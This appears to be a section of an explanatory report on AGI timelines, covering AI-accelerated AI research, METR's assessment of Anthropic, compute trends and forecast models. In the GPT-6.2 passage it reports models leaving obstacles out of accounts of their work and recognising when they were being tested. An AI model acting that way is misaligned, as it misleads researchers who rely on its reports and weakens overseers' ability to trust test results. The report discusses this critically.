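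Language models are also linked to the brain through their training text, which people wrote. A network that predicts this text well has to capture many of the distinctions that people make, whatever its architecture. Schrimpf's team found that even untrained transformers, with random parameters, matched brain recordings to some degree, which suggested that the architecture contributed to the match. Feghhi and colleagues traced the untrained models' match to sentence length and each word's position in the sentence.

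## AI systems doing real research

Yamakawa objected to letting machines search for AGI designs because the computing power was hard to obtain. AI companies now have far more computing power, and their agents write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. If these agents become good enough at research, they might find a method of continual learning, or whatever else large models lack, without drawing on neuroscience. Forecasts of AGI before 2030 depend heavily on this possibility.

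In the AI research feedback loop, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Many writers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), though some reserve that name for AI that builds its successors without human help.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

A company can get more help from AI every year and still see no lasting acceleration in its research. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even though researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first.

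Suppose it takes 12 months to raise a model's ability by ten points on Epoch's index, and the better model then makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next ten points take 1.3 times as much work, they arrive after 12 × 1.3 / 1.5 = 10.4 months, and progress speeds up. If they take 1.8 times as much work, they arrive after 14.4 months, and progress slows even though AI helps more in every round.

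Limited computing power can have the same effect. In the last two rows below, six of the first 12 months are spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI can't shorten that wait by thinking faster. Each improvement again takes 1.3 times as much work as the one before, including the experiments. In the third row, the company's computing power never grows. In the fourth, it grows by 30% with each improvement, which keeps the wait at six months each time.

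| Months taken by each improvement | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work grows 1.3 times | 12 | 10.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Work grows 1.8 times | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 |
| 1.3 times, half of it experiments, fixed computing power | 12 | 13.0 | 14.6 | 17.1 | 20.5 |
| The same, with growing computing power | 12 | 11.2 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

In the fourth row, the intervals keep shrinking but never fall below six months. In the first row, they shrink so fast that infinitely many improvements would fit within 90 months. That is impossible, so something would slow the loop down before then.

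In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. In the example, the factor of 1.5 covers the first two stages and the growing amount of work covers the third. Davidson also separates two questions that people often confuse: when AI will fully automate AI research, and whether progress will then accelerate even if computing power stops growing. Even if the answer to the second is no, a fading loop could still lead to AGI before 2030 if developers were already close.

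### What the companies count

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared software) in May 2026. The company's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It is also impossible to tell from lines of code who did the thinking, since an engineer may spend a morning deciding what an experiment should test before Claude writes all 300 lines of it.

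Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Leading is the fourth level on Anthropic's scale of automation, and people still supervise the work. A personal newsletter, *2027* by therandomarchivist, adds that AI at least collaborated with researchers on more than 90% of the tasks, and that about 30,000 agents were active at once on the main internal platform.

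The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, which may misjudge how much a model contributed. The share of projects led by AI can also rise without people doing any less. If researchers lead 100 projects and agents add 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have done, AI leads 26% of the total.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. The claim seems generous, since by the company's own figures its agents completed only about a third of internal tasks of four to eight hours in October. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of that length. Needing help doesn't rule out the label "intern",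 which could describe anything from a useful assistant to a nearly independent worker.

According to therandomarchivist, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by August. This figure measures research input, not output, so an agent that spends three days on a pointless experiment adds as much to it as one that spends three days finding a better training method. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

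Google's executives have made broader claims with less evidence. On 14 October, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases, and that he expected RSI to speed them up further over the next year. Neither executive cited a measured speed-up, and executives on an earnings call have a reason to be optimistic. Naam points out that Google published its agents' success rates by task length when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but only for a single period, so outsiders can't work out a trend.

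### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR came closer to an independent measurement. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, and on 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held some 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. It also saw the test scores of unreleased models and data on training computation, headcount and agent use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

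The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the METR staff on the project concluded from all their evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

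Much of the evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from models the public can't use. The Indian Express lists three unreleased ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi accepts that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Including the internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and also explains why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5.

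The estimate depends considerably on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or because its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Naam thinks much of the acceleration visible in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with the leaders.

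METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. If scores would have risen by 13 points a year without a temporary setback, comparing the same later progress with that rate gives a ratio of about 1.5.

AECI also consists mainly of tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it could overstate progress on other tasks. METR also gives reasons why the assessment could understate progress. Some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

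Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence allows several interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team disagreed about some of it.

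Thezvi thinks METR is implying that its unpublished case is stronger than the published one. The unpublished case may be more convincing, but it can't have pointed to a much larger number, because METR's overall judgement of about 2 is almost the same as the 1.9 it was able to publish.

The date of AGI depends on whether the faster pace lasts, whatever caused it. If AGI was eight years away at the old pace in November 2026, it would arrive in early 2033 at 1.3 times that pace, in late 2030 at twice the pace and in mid-2029 at three times the pace. Under METR's range of plausible figures, AGI could therefore arrive before or after 2030, even with no further acceleration. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier mainly because of this report.

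### How much of the speed-up came from AI

The cause of the acceleration matters for whether the pace will rise again. METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation, which kept increasing, but no faster than before. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, but says that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate is redacted. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has continued.

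If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI would be making research about 1.7 times as fast. This factor is consistent with Anthropic's earlier statements and helps reconcile them with METR's report. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. In September, it still found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI, and thezvi recalls that its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5.

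Anthropic has committed to act when AI speeds up research by a factor of 2, which Rodriguez describes as enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, according to Rodriguez, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor its own development more closely. The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, and that it still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

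METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report on biological anchors and now works at METR, believes that Anthropic has crossed it.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano are more sceptical about AI's role in the acceleration. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though they leave open how much came from AI. This could be true even if METR is right about training computation, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Outsiders would need the redacted figures to settle the question.

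Davidson argues that a doubling driven by research labour refutes economists who expected a shortage of computing power to immediately cancel the benefit of more labour. He still thinks such a shortage could stop the loop later. The past year is only a limited test of whether it could, because Anthropic's computing power grew throughout, as in the fourth row of the table. The case in the third row, where computing power is fixed, has not been tested. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of these limits changed several times during the investigation.

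### What the researchers themselves report

Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect than METR measured. In informal polls on the company's internal chat in October, users of its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, the estimate was half that. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

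METR had learned from its own 2025 trial to distrust such estimates. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but as IBM recounts, the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI than without. The models in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed. METR (2026) objected to a staff survey on similar grounds in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and also criticized the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

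Even accurate individual estimates of 12 could go with a company that moves only twice as fast. Suppose that AI makes a fraction *f* of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/12)

which equals 2 when *f* is 55%. In that case, doing the same 55% in no time at all would raise the company's pace only to 2.2. Further acceleration would have to come from the other 45%, which includes waiting for experiments and deciding which ones to run. McCandlish said that METR had found AI unable, so far, to make the most important contributions to training on its own. If he is right, the most valuable part of the work is in the 45%.

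### OpenAI's self-improvement rating

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI rated a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High in AI self-improvement. Astra is the first model with this rating that OpenAI has released outside the company. Sol, a smaller model released with it, did not reach that level. The rating appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and thezvi quotes the passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

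In the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI defined "High" as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model can reach this level without being able to build its own successor. The next level, Critical, required either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. METR's estimate for Anthropic, about twice the earlier pace, is far below that fivefold rate.

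In one of the evaluations, Astra rewrote the program that trains a small language model and cut the training time by 42.87% on average, while Sol cut it by 14.59%, according to therandomarchivist. These were short experiments on an H100 AI chip, so the model could try a change, see how long training took and try again. A similar saving on a company's largest training runs would be very valuable, but those runs already use programs that its engineers have spent years improving.

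OpenAI has tightened its controls to match the rating. Before letting more of its staff use Astra for programming, it better isolated its research systems and built Control Room, a central program that monitors models and can stop them (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*, 2026).

Among other defects, OpenAI reports that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to describe their work without mentioning obstacles they had met. This is serious in a research assistant, because a researcher with 50 agents can't repeat 50 experiments and has to rely on the agents' reports to know which results are sound. If the agents leave out that a data set was damaged or that half the runs crashed, the researcher may build months of work on a false finding. Astra also showed more signs of recognising when OpenAI was testing it, which makes its good behaviour in tests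 less reassuring.

RSI Arena, a test researchers published in October, covers more of the work of making a model. Ten AI agents each received a language model that had only been pretrained and a budget for experiments, and all ten turned their model into an assistant. The best assistant, which GPT-6 Astra trained, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the starting model and an existing assistant, therandomarchivist reports. Developers would once have needed a skilled team for this. But people had already worked out how to do it and published many of the methods, so the test can't show whether the agents would discover new ones.

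### Choosing what to investigate

Much of a researcher's value lies in picking questions and judging whether an answer is convincing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested this on two studies for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The studies were unpublished, so the models could not have read the results. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions and did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected the research they produced in both cases. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result.

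Two cases can't establish much. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives, so two average human submissions would both be rejected more than half the time. The authors had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and may have been strict judges. Both companies have released better models since July. But the pattern of competent engineering and unconvincing research agrees with what McCandlish said about Anthropic, and with METR's finding that models fell short when they had to design new tests of AI.

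People discussing the loop often call the missing ability research taste, and thezvi notes that many see it as the main remaining obstacle to automation. The TasteVal benchmark attempts to measure it. Therandomarchivist reports that performance has recently doubled about every three months when progress is measured by computing power for experiments, but every 14.6 months when it is measured by the quality of the final result on a fixed budget. Over a year, the first rate gives a 16-fold improvement and the second less than a 1.8-fold one. Forecasts that AI will take over research in 2027 depend on the first measure being the better guide, though the second is the stricter test.

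### Unsolved problems in mathematics

AI has produced mathematical results that would be remarkable from anyone. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. Once a proof passes these checks, it can be trusted even if the model that wrote it is unreliable.

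In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for an answer to the open question of whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can ever break down. OpenAI has not released the model behind its claim, so outsiders can't repeat the work and can only judge the argument itself.

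On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model. Many include Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. The collection includes a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay problems. It also includes a result about a region where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros. The zeros of this function govern how the prime numbers are distributed.

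The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. A proof would make any such result about a smaller region obsolete. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had produced with Claude. Inc. Russia reports that it ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, which would take 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day. By 27 November, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished a series of independent technical checks, and the proof had passed all the main ones.

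The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, so people can check the statement by eye, and Lean checks the rest. An error is therefore less likely than in an ordinary proof of comparable importance, but nobody yet understands why the argument works. By the end of November, the Clay Institute had not recognised the problem as solved. This is weak evidence against the proof, because the institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Under those rules, neither this proof nor one for Navier–Stokes could win the prize before late 2028.

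If the proof holds up, it refutes the claim that language models can only recombine what people already know, at least in any sense that doesn't also apply to mathematicians. It is much weaker evidence that they can do the rest of what AGI requires, because mathematicians had already chosen the question and agreed that it was important, and a model could test every step as often as needed. Alpöge, who worked with Claude, is also a specialist in the field, and an outsider can't easily tell how much he contributed.

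Physics has fewer such checks. On 25 November, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published 83 pages on a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity that he had worked out with GPT-6 Astra. Nathaniel Craig also used GPT-6 Astra to propose a way of putting the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, on a grid of points in space and time. Physicists have attempted this for more than 50 years. Craig says that his proposal needs more work before anyone can use it, and physicists are still debating Chandrasekaran's approach. Inc. Russia adds that researchers in physics, chemistry and biology also have to run experiments that AI can't speed up.

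AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and biology in this respect. Software can score a new training method, but each check requires a training run, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Davidson also raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on methods that work only at large scale. Thousands of agents running small experiments would not find those methods, however good their research taste.

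## Trend extrapolations and timeline models

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide how fast the trend will continue and what level it must reach before AGI arrives. Past data help with estimating the rate, but the level is largely a matter of judgement because nobody has seen an AGI.

### Computation, money, electricity and text

Developers improve models by training them with more computation and by finding more efficient methods. Forecasters multiply the gains from each to estimate growth in "effective compute". If a company's largest training run uses four times as much computation as last year's, and its methods now need a third as much computation for the same result, its effective compute has grown 12-fold.

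Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind estimates that effective compute has grown at least tenfold a year for the past decade, according to the Russian-language article *Что будет после AGI* ("what comes after AGI"). He estimates that each year better chips provided about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, better algorithms contributed a factor of 3 to 6, and larger budgets accounted for the rest.

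Researchers have to infer algorithmic progress by comparing how much computation older and newer models need to reach the same score. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation a language model needs for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold progress a year.

Also in 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how large a training run companies could carry out by 2030 if they were willing to pay for it. They found that electricity would be the tightest limit, allowing about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. Chips and data would allow several times more. Leading training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate they would reach the electricity limit near the end of 2029. In a September 2025 analysis for Google DeepMind,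 Epoch again expected that scaling could continue to 2030, with runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP on clusters that cost over $100 billion and draw gigawatts of power.

An H100 chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws about 1.4 kilowatts and performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. One gigawatt could power 700,000 of them, which would do about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Epoch's limit is 80 times higher. A company could reach it with five times the power, training runs three times as long, and chips that perform about five times as many operations per joule. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the biggest operating site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. Sevilla and colleagues had expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, so builders have almost reached the bottom of that range with more than three years left.

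Money may limit the growth of training runs before electricity does. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. With chips improving 1.5-fold per dollar, this spending buys about 2.7 times as much new computing power as the year before. To make training runs four times as large, companies would have to devote a bigger share of their machines to training or train for longer, and they can't keep doing either for many years. If spending kept rising by 77% a year, it would pass $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of the present American economy.

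Text is also finite. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, about eight times what Qwen3 trained on, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Under the usual rule for using training computation efficiently, developers increase parameters and tokens in the same proportion, so computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. Eight times as much text would therefore support 64 times as much computation, or three years of fourfold annual growth. After that, developers would depend on video, model-written text, and tasks for reinforcement learning.

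### Ord's slowdown

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects AI progress to slow. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

Part of Ord's case is that companies have used up a one-off chance to expand reinforcement learning enormously with little increase in total computation. When they began training models to reason, reinforcement learning took up a very small share of the total. Suppose it takes 1% as much computation as pretraining. Making it 100 times larger only doubles the total, but making it 100 times larger again multiplies the total by about 50. He also estimated in 2025, from charts that OpenAI had published, that developers needed about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the same gain as letting a model think 100 times as long. But longer thinking adds to the cost of every use.

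Developers can avoid this by finding more efficient methods, and METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that they have been doing so. But Anthropic's computing power also kept growing, and Ord's forecast covers 2027 onward, so the evidence doesn't refute it.

Some forecasters who expect AGI much earlier than Ord does agree with him that growth will slow. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it projects slower growth in computing power and human labour in later years, which is one reason its forecasts have a long tail of late dates. It disagrees with Ord mainly about whether AI will take over AI research before the slowdown matters.

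### From sixteen hours to a working year

METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, is a convenient starting point. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, the time it takes to reach a horizon of *H* hours is

*D* × log₂(*H* / 16)

A working month, about 167 hours, is 3.4 doublings away, and a working year, about 2,000 hours, is 7 doublings away. In a chart that Naam reproduces, the same model's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, so each target is two doublings further away by that measure.

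| Doubling time | 50% horizon of a month | 50% horizon of a year | 80% horizon of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | January 2027 | December 2027 | June 2028 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 | March 2029 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 | June 2031 |
| 12 months | August 2029 | March 2033 | March 2035 |

The first row is close to METR's estimate for models since 2024, and the 7-month row is close to its estimate for the whole period since 2019. The two rows differ by more than two years on when the horizon reaches a year. An error in the starting point matters much less. If the true figure in March was 8 hours, every date at a 4-month doubling moves back by 4 months.

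The table also assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last. If each took 10% less time, starting from 4 months, the 50% horizon would reach a year in December 2027 instead of July 2028. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in July 2029, even if models had started at 16 seconds instead of 16 hours. Critics of the AI Futures Project's 2025 model objected to this kind of curve because it makes the present state of AI almost irrelevant. There is some reason to expect the curve to bend upwards, since a person who can handle a one-year project can usually handle a two-year one, but the data can't show how sharply it bends.

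Even a system with a year-long time horizon would not be AGI. It would still fail half the tasks of that length, and the measure covers mostly software tasks, not learning on the job or an ordinary adult's everyday abilities.

Measurements of real work imply later dates. Naam's estimate of OpenAI's 80% horizon in October 2026 is 16 minutes, which is almost 13 doublings short of a working year. Those doublings would take until early 2031 at 4 months each, or until 2034 at 7 months each. Naam adds that the original AI 2027 scenario, described below, overestimated the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100, though he concedes that this is only about seven doublings. The dates therefore depend on whether horizons grow as fast on real work as on tests, and his data from June to October suggest that they don't.

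### The AI Futures Project's model

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The project's current model simulates progress from today's AI to superintelligence through a series of milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding |
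| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

When the project's charts refer to AGI, they mean TED-AI. This is a higher standard than the Forecasting Research Institute's.

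In the model, AI first takes over coding, then improves at research taste, and so speeds up its own development. Each author chooses a range of values for the uncertain quantities, and the simulation runs many times with different values from those ranges. Each published median therefore depends on one author's judgement of the inputs, though all the authors use the same equations.

The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in this method. They could not tell what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed about how sharply the trend would bend upwards. They added two alternatives, company revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which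 AI speeds up programmers.

They give most weight to uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. If the excess doubles every *D* months, the time until the automated coder is

*D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

where *u* is the uplift now and *U* is the uplift that an automated coder would provide. Kokotajlo's central values in August 2026 were 2 for *u*, 20 for *U* and 5 months for *D*, which gives 4.25 doublings and a date of May 2028. Changing one value at a time shows how much rests on each.

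| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4 | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An automated coder gives an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Each of these values has some support. A METR study published in February 2026 found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April gave an average of 4. Seven months earlier, the staff's figure had been 1.25, so the excess over 1 had grown 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. They accept that staff probably exaggerate. If staff exaggerated every excess by the same factor, the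 doubling time would not change, but the automated coder would seem nearer than it is.

The authors found that the leading AI developer's annualized revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. They extend this relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company that has just built an automated coder. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift but is a less direct measure, since a company can also raise revenue by giving more of its chips to customers, and nobody knows how much revenue an automated coder would bring in.

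The three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which he took as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he guessed the inputs to all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing values.

### How the medians moved

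The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The medians have moved earlier ever since.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
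| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

All these dates are medians for the automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to METR's faster trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. With a 4-month doubling time, that cut alone moves his date about six months earlier.

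The forecasts were more uncertain than single dates suggest. In August, Kokotajlo put an 80% probability on the automated coder arriving between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The model gave Halstead a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% to allow for unnoticed mistakes. Lifland had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model, moving its median for a slightly stronger milestone from December 2028 to 2030. In August, he still thought 2030 was more accurate.

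In April the authors judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, and in August 70% to 90% as fast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) contains the group's largest revision, made in November after METR's assessment of Anthropic. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo had given the superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median for it had been about 2030, according to a post of his that thezvi quotes. The two updates focus on different milestones, so comparing their headline dates understates the change since August.

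Press reports that put Kokotajlo's date at 2034 rely on the December 2025 model, and the date is for superintelligence. The project tried to correct such reports in January. According to the Longterm Wiki, several newspapers had compared the project's old modes with its new medians, which made the change in its forecast look larger than it was. The mode is the most likely year, while the median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the rest evenly over the following 20 years, the mode is 2027 and the median is 2035. The subtitle of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was already "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", because Kokotajlo's median was a year later than his mode.

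### What the November revision rests on

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then below 4%. Lifland and colleagues also used several methods to re-estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

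| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | during 2027 |
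| Keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives a later date if the simulations must also show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because the ones that do grow more slowly. It is the least trustworthy of the six, since it relies on the few simulations that matched an observation that was very unlikely under the model. Suppose someone had been 90% confident in the model and thought such a speed-up had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. Since it had a 4% chance under the model, observing it would reduce their confidence to about 55% by Bayes' theorem. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

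The straight-line extrapolation doesn't have this problem. It assumes no further acceleration and still gives 2027, which is the authors' best answer to anyone who doubts the feedback loop. But the date depends on how they measure research taste and how much of it they think a superhuman researcher needs. TasteVal's two rates, a doubling every 3 months or every 14.6 months, show how much such a choice can matter.

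Most of the methods also depend on evidence from one company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. At the bottom of METR's range, progress is 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. That would hardly be surprising, since the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi.

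OpenAI's figures support the lower end. On 18 November, the company published research with richer data than METR could release about Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small rise in its own rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's. Both results could be right, since Anthropic may have been catching up or using AI better. But if AI research everywhere were about to become automated, OpenAI's progress should have sped up noticeably too, because its agents are about as capable as Anthropic's.

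Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that Garicano and Imas found that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes a runaway loop less likely, but progress can still be fast as long as companies can pay the rising price.

### From AI research to everything else

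In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely accepted METR's findings, then became uneasy about how forecasters had used them. He thinks Anthropic's computing power for experiments, as distinct from training runs, probably drove much of the acceleration. If so, AI contributed less to it, and the pace depends more on buying chips.

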